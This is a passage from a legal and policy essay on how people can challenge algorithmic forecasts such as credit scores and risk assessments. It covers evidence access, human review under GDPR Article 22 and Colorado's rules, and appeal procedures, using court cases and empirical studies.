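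The court thus treated a chance to correct the inputs as enough. It tried to limit the harm by telling judges not to let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and by requiring written warnings about the tool's weaknesses, including the secrecy and the missing study. The warnings may make a judge more careful, but they don't help a defendant much. A judge who reads that the tool may not suit the local population still can't tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

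Houston's school district used a secret model from the software company SAS to rate teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with the results the model predicted, and planned to dismiss teachers with poor scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores from the information available. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

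The case also shows that a right to correct an input is of little use if the organisation can refuse to recalculate, even when everyone accepts the correction. Each teacher's score depended on data about the others. The district had told teachers that fixing an error for one of them would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis and could change everybody else's scores, so it wouldn't make corrections once the analysis was finished.

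The judge let SAS keep its method secret, reasoning that a public body should give up a policy if it can't explain the resulting high-stakes decisions without revealing a trade secret. This puts the burden on the district, which is sensible because the district chose to buy a model that its employees couldn't check. But his reasoning relied on the teachers' constitutional protection against losing a public job without fair procedure. Someone refused a loan by a private company has no such protection, and Loomis lost even though he had a stronger interest at stake than the teachers did.

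In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the plaintiffs' lawyers found faults in a formula that nobody could have found in an individual file. Idaho used the formula to estimate the needs of adults with developmental disabilities from an assessment form and set their care budgets, and many people's budgets fell sharply. Once the lawyers could examine how the state had built the formula, they learned that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its past records as incomplete or implausible and fitted the formula to the rest. The formula's results also differed between parts of the state. The federal judge held that it was too unreliable to meet the constitution's requirement of fair procedure, and the state had to replace it.

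A person whose assessment form was correct would have seen only that her budget was too small. The plaintiffs won with evidence about how the formula was made, and it took a group of them, with experienced lawyers and experts, to find it.

### The study of 168 cases

Stewart has tried to measure how much access to evidence matters. He or she collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, and recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained. By the end of the study, 120 disputes had been resolved. Challengers who had obtained some evidence won 101 of 109 (93%), while those who had obtained none won 1 of 11. That one win involved mass lockouts from California's unemployment benefit system, which officials reversed after public outcry and pressure from legislators.

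The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. People who had evidence won over 90% of the time whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail, partially or not at all. People lost all four cases in which they received a detailed explanation but no evidence. That is too few to establish a pattern, but it fits the argument that an explanation only helps someone who can check it.

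The gap between 93% and 9% is large, but it doesn't show that giving people evidence would make them win. Lawyers turn down claims they can't prove, so many hopeless cases never reach court. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, and organisations often settle when they know the documents will embarrass them. The figures could look much the same if disclosure had no effect but went mainly to people with good claims. Stewart acknowledges all this and treats the study as evidence of where challenges fail.

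The study's method of classifying cases creates another difficulty. A person counted as having partial evidence if she had seen only the system's outputs or could infer a pattern from data about many people. In doubtful cases, Stewart asked whether the person could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the software penalised applicants over 50. People who win can nearly always make such a claim, so the measure of evidence partly reflects how good the case was. One researcher classified all the cases, then classified 50 of them again two weeks later and reached the same answer on evidence in 47. This shows consistency, but a second person who didn't know the outcomes might have classified some cases differently.

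Few of the winners resembled our applicant. Government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the 120 resolved cases, and they obtained evidence in every one. Victories included regulators' findings and settlements of at least $50,000, which is more than most people borrow. In one of Stewart's examples, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law won $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, because records of many applications showed that its software rejected older applicants. As in the Finnish credit case, proving that the decisions used an unlawful criterion was enough to win.

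Evidence can also be useless if the law doesn't recognise the complaint. In six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access to the algorithms but lost because an American statute shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An applicant who proved that her lender had ignored her rent record could also lose, unless a law or policy required the lender to consider it.

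### Querying the model

Stewart proposes letting people who receive an adverse decision test the model themselves. The person would have 30 days to request access to a copy of the model version used for the decision. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own file and see the score for each, but not the formula or the training data. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote similarly suggest giving people a limited number of attempts to test changes they choose.

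This would let our applicant delete the false debt, see the forecast fall from 24% to 15%, and attach the result to her appeal. The lender couldn't then reply that the entry had made no difference. She could also change only her postcode, a test the lender would be unlikely to run for her.

Stewart illustrates the idea with Maria, an invented job applicant aged 58. Software scores her CV at 0.42, but she needs 0.60 for an interview. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Under the proposal, a person could appeal if a change that shouldn't matter moved them across the cut-off, more than 15 places in a ranking out of 100, or more than 5 places if they were already close to the cut-off. The employer would have to justify the difference, but the decision wouldn't be reversed automatically. The employer might argue that a 2011 graduate has more recent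 training, and an independent person would decide whether that was a good reason.

The proposal suits software that reads CVs better than it suits lending. Regulators would list changes that ought to make no difference, such as formatting a name differently or using another word for the same illness. But a loan file consists mostly of numbers, and a different income or a newer account is supposed to change the score. Our applicant could prove that an input affected her score, but she would need some other reason to think it had too much effect. She couldn't test her rent record at all, because the model has no input for it.

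Stewart expects standard tests of protected traits to take 10 to 15 of the fifty queries, leaving 35 to 40 to test a person's own suspicions. That is enough to change each trait separately, but not to try all 63 combinations of six traits.

The limit exists because companies worry that people will use the query results to copy a model or cheat it. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to map where a model changes its decision. That is plausible for a complicated model with hundreds of inputs, but not for a simple scorecard. If a scorecard has 12 inputs, each divided into five ranges, there are 48 ways to change one of an applicant's answers. Someone who already knew where the ranges began and ended could try each change and learn the points for every answer. People could also pool their queries or sell them.

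The risk of letting people test a score depends on its inputs. A person who learns that the age of her oldest account is worth 30 points can't make the account older, but if she learns that a different job title is worth 30 points, she may be tempted to lie. That is a fair worry for a lender that doesn't check job titles. American courts already use the PSA, whose points table is public, and its inputs are mostly official records that a defendant can't alter. Lenders could therefore allow free testing of the inputs they verify and restrict testing of the ones they don't. For fraud detection, where knowing the method would help people evade it, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests.

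Companies could also cheat. A lender might give applicants a compliant version of its model and use another one for real decisions, much as some carmakers programmed their engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced audits, compulsory logs and penalties for treating test queries differently from real ones. If a company had deleted the version it used, the appeal body could assume that the missing evidence would have favoured the applicant.

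## The right to human review

Even an applicant with good evidence needs somebody to consider it. Laws and company policies often promise that a human will be involved, but that can mean very different things. An official may look at the score before signing the first decision, as bail judges do. A reviewer may reconsider a refusal at the person's request, as a lender's complaints department does. An independent tribunal may decide the case again, as judges do with asylum claims.

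The employee who signs our applicant's refusal does not know about her nine years of rent payments. A reviewer can read her landlord's letter but works for the company that set the cut-off. A tribunal would have no stake in the outcome, but disputes over private loans rarely reach one. In Britain, the free and independent Financial Ombudsman Service hears complaints about refused credit. It mainly considers whether the lender treated the customer fairly, and usually lets the lender decide whom to lend to.

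### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The best-known right to human review is in Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

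These rights are weaker than they sound. The human who intervenes works for the company, and Article 22 doesn't specify what a person must show for a challenge to succeed. A lender that considers our applicant's letter and refuses her again may have done everything the article requires.

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an applicant loses the right to have anyone reconsider a decision if an employee played a real part in making it. A lender can therefore weaken an applicant's position by having someone look at the score before the refusal goes out. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, under which token involvement doesn't count. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal similarly found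 that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in dismissing several drivers for alleged fraud.

A purely symbolic signature clearly leaves a decision within Article 22. But suppose an employee spends five minutes on each file, can approve anyone, and agrees with the score 95% of the time. That may well be enough to take the decision outside the article. If so, the applicant loses her right under Article 22 to tell a reviewer about her rent record, which the employee never knew about.

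### Scores that someone else calculates

Companies can also divide the work so that nobody seems to have made an automated decision. A lender refused a loan to a German applicant, known in court as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-reporting agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

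In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The EU judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

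The ruling sensibly puts the duty to explain on the organisation that can perform it, but this works less well for the right to human intervention. An employee at SCHUFA can recheck a score but can't grant a loan, and has no reason to consider a landlord's letter if the scoring method ignores rent. The Court also gave no figure for how strongly a lender must draw on a score. A lender that follows the score in 99% of cases is surely covered, but one that combines it with an interview and its own records may not be. The applicant usually can't find out which kind of lender refused her.

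Our applicant doesn't need to rely on the *SCHUFA* ruling if her lender calculates the 24% itself and refuses everyone above 20%, because the lender then makes the whole decision automatically.

### Changes in Britain and the EU

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the United Kingdom with new Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Companies no longer need one of the three permitted grounds for most automated decisions, although strict limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. In return, a company must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

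Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. That could help our applicant if the lender argues that an employee made the decision, because the more the forecast determined the result, the harder it is to call the employee's part meaningful. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count, so they could strengthen or weaken the protection without a new Act.

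She loses little from the change, because a lender could already argue that it needed automation to enter into a loan contract. People whose cases fitted none of the old grounds for automation have lost more, because they could once object to the automation itself and can now object only to the result.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. It would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Regulators now read "necessary" strictly, so a lender that automates only to save money cannot be sure its automated decisions are lawful. The proposal would settle that point in the lender's favour and keep the right to human intervention.

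### The fine on Uber

Regulators have mostly used Article 22 against companies that had no human reviewer at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) from CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaints.

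Uber has appealed the fine, and no court has ruled on it. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations.

The case gives little guidance on forecasts. A suspicion of fraud concerns something the driver has already done, and a rating records what customers thought of past journeys. A driver accused of taking a needless detour could have shown a reviewer that the road was closed. Nobody had to decide how a reviewer should treat a person whose file is correct but whose forecast is unfavourable.

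A smaller case is closer to our applicant's. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give proper reasons to customers who asked why its software had refused them credit cards despite their good credit records. Here too the regulator punished a failure of procedure and did not decide who should have got a card.

The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, covers people who find work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers who ask for a review can demand a written reply within two weeks. This protects them better than Article 22 alone, which gives no right to human review when a human made the original decision.

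### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Colorado has tried to say what a reviewer must actually do. Under the law that the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2026, a review is meaningful only if the reviewer meets five conditions:

- They have the authority to approve, change or override the decision.
- They consider the relevant primary evidence that is available.
- They have been trained to conduct the review.
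- They do not default to the system's output.
- They have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of inputs behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The law also avoids the problem with Article 22, because it applies whenever an automated output is more than a trivial factor in the decision, even if a person made the final choice. In August the attorney general asked for comments on two tests for what counts as trivial. According to the law-firm blog Byte Back (2026), the second would make it easier for companies to avoid the law, because they could point to a knowledgeable employee who had looked at other information.

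Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. If a system produces a score about a person and the decision-maker looks at it before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score mattered. An employer or lender can rebut this with evidence of what else the decision-maker considered, how much time they had and whether they could disagree with the score. In Europe, by contrast, a human signature can help a company avoid its duties.

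The right to review extends only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft listed seven factors for judging what is reasonable, including the harm to the person, whether it can be undone, the cost of the review and the size of the company. Under the draft, a review was presumed reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. In other cases, too, the company had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable.

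A refused loan is usually a weaker case for human review than a lost home. Suppose our lender earns £300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £1,200 on a default. An applicant whose real risk is 10% earns it £150 on average. If one review in five finds such an applicant, the average review earns the lender £30, which might pay for an hour of a trained employee's time. A lender that considered only its own profit could reasonably refuse to review complicated cases. The draft requires the lender to consider more than its profit, but doesn't specify how much weight to give a disappointed borrower's loss.

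The August draft also gave a worrying example. A shopper applies for a store's credit card at the till, the system refuses her, and she asks for a human review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal. The draft said the reviewer needn't examine the underlying evidence, because the system worked as expected.

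This is hard to reconcile with the statute, under which a meaningful review considers the relevant evidence. If a lender could treat our applicant the same way, the reviewer would only confirm that the model had produced 24% and that this is above 20%. The same draft gives a fuller review to people who say that the system lacked important information. For example, the reviewer reads the evidence of the tenant cleared of breaches. So our applicant should write that the model had no information about her rent and enclose the landlord's letter, rather than simply write that the forecast is wrong.

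Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, which the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed as a comment on the rules, makes the related point that people must know the grounds of a decision before they can object to it. Someone who doesn't know that the model leaves out rent has no reason to mention theirs.

Another provision in the August draft treats a complete reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. This is a weak test because a reviewer who decided by coin toss would reverse half the decisions. The department revised the draft in October, so anyone relying on its details should check them against the adopted rules. Enforcement may also be lenient at first. Crenshaw complains on behalf of business that the attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and asks for a delay of at least twelve months.

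### A reviewer with the same file and the same score

Colorado's five conditions describe the reviewer but don't specify what question the reviewer has to answer. When the lender refuses someone for earning less than £25,000, the reviewer knows that a payslip for £25,200 reverses the decision, but nobody has told the reviewer what would be grounds for rejecting a 24% forecast. Suppose our applicant's reviewer is honest, well trained and free to approve her, but has only the score and the information the model used.

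Such a reviewer can look for mistakes in the file and for signs that the model doesn't suit the applicant. An income of £23,400 beside a monthly salary payment of £2,600 suggests a mistake. A debt that dates from when she was twelve probably belongs to someone else. The reviewer might also notice that she recently moved from another country, and that the lender built its model on people with long British records. Any of these would give the reviewer a reason to distrust the 24% forecast without having a better one.

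If nothing of the kind turns up, the reviewer can only look at the same facts and form a different opinion. For example, a reviewer might approve the 10 who seem most reliable out of 100 refused applicants, each with a forecast 24% chance of default. If the reviewer's impressions don't help predict default, about 2.4 of the 10 will default. The lender usually earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it would gain 7.6 units and lose 9.6. For the lender to break even, only 2 of the 10 can default. An experienced reviewer might manage that modest improvement on chance.

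The lender would need to follow about 860 approved appeals for two years each to have a good chance of telling a reviewer whose approved applicants default 20% of the time from one whose approved applicants default 24% of the time. Until then, two conscientious reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same file, and neither the applicant nor the lender could tell which reviewer was wrong.

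Reviewers also have a reason to uphold refusals. If a reviewer approves someone who then defaults, the lender's accounts show the default under the reviewer's name. But nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so neither the forecast nor the reviewer who upheld it can be shown to be wrong. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high score takes a similar but worse risk, because newspapers may report the mistake.

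When an appeal includes overruling evidence, such as the landlord's letter, the reviewer has to decide whether it lowers the forecast from 24% to 20%. The reviewer can get this wrong, but the question is definite enough for the two sides to argue about the answer.

### How people treat scores in practice

The evidence is mixed on whether people will simply do what the computer recommends, as critics of human review often predict. For *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, 1,345 of them civil servants. The participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts after seeing a forecast of each teacher's performance. They followed the forecast no more often when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a human expert.

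People can follow advice too readily even if they have no special faith in computers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system about as often as a fair one. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people AI recommendations about job candidates. Without recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races equally often. When the recommendations favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. These were simulations, with no applicant who could complain, but they suggest that a reviewer won't reliably notice bias by looking at one recommendation at a time.

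Judges, by contrast, often depart from the forecasts they are given. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million criminal cases from the state. The law changed how judges set bail at first, but the number of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. A defendant's score, whether low or high, therefore did not determine whether they were released.

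For an appeal, it matters more whether people disagree with the score in the right cases. Most of the judges Angelova and her colleagues studied did not. The best evidence that people can comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-protection hotline see a score from 1 to 20 for each report of suspected abuse or neglect. For a time, the system miscalculated some inputs and showed the wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

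They had information that the model lacked, because they had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records themselves. Our applicant wants her reviewer to be in much the same position, which is very different from that of the reviewer with the same file and the same score. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) found that, on average across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help only where people alone were more accurate than the AI.

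A risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. In *Algorithmic risk assessments can alter human decision-making processes in high-stakes government contexts*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) had 2,140 people make simulated decisions about bail or government home-improvement loans. Seeing a risk score improved their predictions, but in the loan experiment it also made them more cautious about risk, which reduced the aid they gave out by 8.3%. Someone who reviews our applicant's case with "24%" printed at the top of the file may give less thought to what the loan would do for her.

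In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools and blame staff when things go wrong. He proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a tool.

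His criticism is strong when applied to the officials who sign the first decision, because nearly all the research is about them. It is weaker when applied to reviews on request, where the reviewer sees a small number of cases, chosen by people who think something has gone wrong, and often has evidence that nobody considered before. There is little research on how these reviewers treat forecasts. Success rates in benefit tribunals are only indirect evidence, because most of those cases involve stated criteria rather than forecasts.

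### Forecasts of nursing care

In one case from American health insurance, the reviewer does have a standard. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pays for a limited stay in a nursing facility after a hospital admission if the patient needs skilled care every day. Many people get Medicare through private insurers, under a version called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has used a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient's stay will last by comparing the patient with millions of earlier ones.

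In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle at 91. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family paid for about a year until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the nH Predict tool override doctors' judgement and that it disciplined employees who departed from the forecast. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate.

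UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide that helps staff and families plan for a patient's care, and that doctors decide coverage under Medicare's criteria.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, partly because the insurer had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. He also excused the plaintiffs from finishing the official appeals process first. He made no finding about whether UnitedHealth's staff had followed the tool or how accurate it was.

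The plaintiffs base the 90% figure on the proportion of refusals that were reversed when patients appealed, and they say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Nobody knows whether the rest had equally good cases. A reversal also shows only that the insurer should have kept paying, and the forecast may still have been accurate.

Separately from the lawsuit, a US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, though the figures don't show that nH Predict caused the rise. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, and that the insurers' own reviewers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals appealed. That figure covers all kinds of treatment, and missing paperwork probably explains many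 of the reversals, but it shows that a company's reviewers can overturn a large share of the decisions appealed to them.

These reviewers have an advantage over a lender's, because coverage legally depends on whether the patient needs skilled care now, and a doctor can determine that by examining him. If nH Predict forecasts 17 days and on day 18 he still can't stand without a therapist, the forecast was wrong in his case. Medicare's administrators told insurers in February 2024 that they could use software to predict the length of a stay but could not end a patient's coverage based on the prediction alone. Our applicant's reviewer has no such question to answer, because the lender's only test is the forecast itself.

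The standard helps only if reviewers are free to apply it. If UnitedHealth disciplined employees who departed from the forecast, as the plaintiffs allege, the people making its initial decisions had written criteria but were in effect told to follow the forecast.

### A tool that assessors reportedly can't override

Since November 2025, the Australian government's Support at Home programme has paid for older people's care in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in a questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. A formula then uses the answers to assign the person one of eight funding levels. According to press reports, assessors can't override the level, even when they think it is wrong.

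If the reports are accurate, the assessor has the best information about the applicant's needs but can act on it only by choosing how to fill in the form. An assessor who thinks the level is too low may be tempted to adjust the answers until it rises. That might help the applicant, but the assessor's judgment would then appear on record to match the formula's result, and the department could not learn how often its tool is wrong.

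The applicant can ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, so she has the independent hearing that our borrower lacks. But the tribunal applies the same law as the official whose decision it reviews. If her entitlement legally depends on how much care she needs, tribunal members can hear from her daughter and her doctor and reach their own view. If the law instead defines her entitlement as whatever level the formula produces, they can correct a wrong answer on the form but must then accept the result.

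## Procedures for appealing a single forecast

Whether a tribunal can look behind a formula depends on how lawmakers wrote the right to appeal. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort such rights along two axes. One is how much the law settles in advance. Under a contestation rule, lawmakers fix details such as the notice a person must receive and the deadlines for complaining and replying. Under a contestation standard, they announce a right to contest and leave the details to whoever applies it. The other axis is whether the law also fixes the grounds on which a person can win, which makes the right substantive as well as procedural. Existing laws supply an example of each combination:

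| | Procedure only | Grounds as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets people contest certain automated decisions but sets no deadline or test for an objection | The EU's "right to be forgotten", under which people can ask a search engine to drop results about them that are inadequate, irrelevant or excessive |
| **Rule** | The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which a website that took down a user's upload after a copyright complaint must restore it 10 to 14 working days after the user objects, unless the complainant sues | The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lists the billing errors a credit card customer can dispute |

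The Billing Act is the most useful of the four to someone with a small dispute. A customer has 60 days to write to the card company about an error the Act lists, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, and it can't collect the disputed sum in the meantime. Lawmakers could easily apply the same deadlines to forecasts, but the list of errors would be harder to adapt because every error on it concerns something that has already happened.

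The European Commission's draft of the EU's newest credit law gave consumers a right to contest an automated credit assessment, but the final directive of 2023 replaced this with a right to request a review (Svetlichnaya, 2025, *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions*). The lender must tell a refused consumer that the assessment was automated and how to challenge it. EU countries were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. Neither version includes any account of what should persuade the reviewer, and this omission probably matters more than the change of wording.

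### A hearing before the refusal takes effect

The timing of a hearing matters most when an official is about to take away something a person already has. According to Columbia University's *contestability and law*, New York City stopped the welfare payments of the plaintiff in *Goldberg v. Kelly* without a full hearing. A win months later would not have paid for his food in the meantime. Lyons and colleagues report that good practice in Australia is to warn a person that a decision will probably go against them and let them respond before it is made. The warning also helps with forecasts, because the person can supply missing facts before anyone has a refusal to defend.

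American bail law has the most demanding procedure for appealing a forecast. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows federal judges to jail defendants before trial because they are dangerous. Prosecutors used it against Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro, whom they described as the boss and a captain of the Genovese crime family. They summarised wiretapped conversations and said two witnesses would testify to Salerno's part in two murder conspiracies. Salerno replied with character witnesses and a doctor's letter, and Cafaro said the conversations were just "tough talk". The judge detained both men. An appeals court then struck down this part of the Act, reasoning that the criminal law holds people responsible for what they have done, not for what they might do.

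In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the US Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It saw "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct" and relied heavily on the Act's procedure. The Act covers only serious charges. The defendant can have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine any witness who appears. Prosecutors must show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. A judge who orders detention must put the findings and reasons in writing, and the defendant can appeal at once. As the appeals court explained in *United States v. Al-Azzawy*, the hearing takes place at the defendant's first appearance before a judge, and without good cause the defence can delay it by at most five days and the prosecution by at most three.

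A defendant can't prove that he would behave if released, but the Act lets him propose conditions, such as a curfew or living with his brother, and prosecutors must then explain why those wouldn't be enough. He can also bring up facts that a scoring tool would ignore. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings*, the judge must consider his history and characteristics, including his character, family ties and employment. The judge can reopen the hearing if important new information emerges later.

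*Salerno* is weaker authority for forecasting than it may seem. The defendants challenged the whole Act, so the Court asked only whether its procedures were adequate for at least some people. The Court cited no figures on how often judges' forecasts of danger come true. The right to cross-examine is also of little use when prosecutors summarise what their witnesses would say, as they did in this case, because the defence has no witness to question. Prosecutors had persuaded a judge that no conditions of release would make Cafaro safe. But Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out in his dissent that in October 1986, less than seven months after Cafaro's arrest, the government agreed to release him on a $1 million bond because he had become an informant.

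An experiment in Baltimore gives better evidence that hearings change results. Douglas Colbert, Ray Paternoster and Shawn Bushway (2002) arranged lawyers for some poor defendants at their bail hearings. In *Do Attorneys Really Matter?*, they report that judges released represented defendants without bail more than two and a half times as often as unrepresented ones. The experiment measured release, so it does not show whether the judges also forecast better.

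If lenders had to meet the same burden of proof as prosecutors, they could refuse almost nobody. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) proposes a burden that lenders could meet, which is to show that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. For a forecast, the lender might have to show that it is reasonably sure the applicant's risk is above 20%. Suppose it estimates her risk at 24%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the error is normally distributed, the chance that her real risk exceeds 20% is about 79%. If the standard error is 8 points, because the lender has few past borrowers like her, that chance is only 69%. Lawyers often put clear and convincing evidence at around 75%, so on that standard the lender would win in the first case and lose in the second. Unlike a fixed cut-off, this burden gives the lender a reason to find out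 more about unusual applicants.

The cost depends on the form of the hearing. A court hearing for every refused loan would be excessive, but a letter giving the applicant three weeks to respond to an intended refusal costs little. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the number of errors an extra safeguard would prevent, and the safeguard's cost to the government. It let officials stop disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing, partly because the evidence consisted mostly of medical reports that a claimant could answer in writing. Evidence about a borrower is also mostly written.

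### What defeats a forecast

A hearing is of little use if neither side knows what would change the result. A published standard prevents this by stating in advance which facts count against a forecast and how much each one counts.

The Federal Housing Administration, which insures American mortgages, has something similar. Lenders run each application through its scorecard, and a person must decide any case marked "refer" under published limits. Normally the mortgage payment may take up to 31% of the borrower's income, and all debts together up to 43%. For borrowers with a good enough credit score, one "compensating factor" raises these limits to 37% and 47%. One such factor is a new mortgage payment hardly higher than the borrower's current housing cost, provided they have paid that cost reliably for a year.

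Our lender could publish a similar list. Suppose one item is four years of documented, on-time rent, and the lender divides the applicant's odds of default by 1.2 for it. Her odds fall from 0.316 to 0.263, or a 20.8% chance of default. She would still be refused, but she would miss the cutoff by less than a percentage point. A list like this turns part of the forecast back into a stated criterion, which a payslip or a bank statement can settle. But it is as crude as any other rule. It gives the same reduction for nine years of rent as for four, and it can't include every fact that might matter.

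The lender therefore also needs to admit overruling evidence that isn't on the list. The applicant would explain what the model left out, why it makes her less likely to default, and how the lender can check it. The reviewer would have to answer each substantial point, a duty that *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends for appeals against AI decisions in general. Without this duty, a lender could accept the landlord's letter and refuse her again without responding to what it says.

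New evidence can reverse many refusals. In 2021 Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, began to let its software look for rent payments in applicants' bank statements. In a sample of recent applicants whom the software hadn't approved and who hadn't owned a home in the previous three years, the company had estimated that 17% would have qualified if the software had counted their rent. This was the company's own estimate, and it doesn't measure how well those people would have repaid. The software ignored poor rent records, so applicants had nothing to lose by sharing their statements. Ignoring poor records helps applicants, but it also means that those with no good record to show are riskier on average than they look.

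### A reviewer who sees the score last

A reviewer who first sees a forecast score, such as 24%, may find it hard to think about the case afresh. One remedy is to have the reviewer form a view before seeing the score.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?*, an experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's were less likely to agree with it, and they took no longer over the task. They were less likely to agree regardless of whether the AI was right, so the order did not make them better at recognising its mistakes. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

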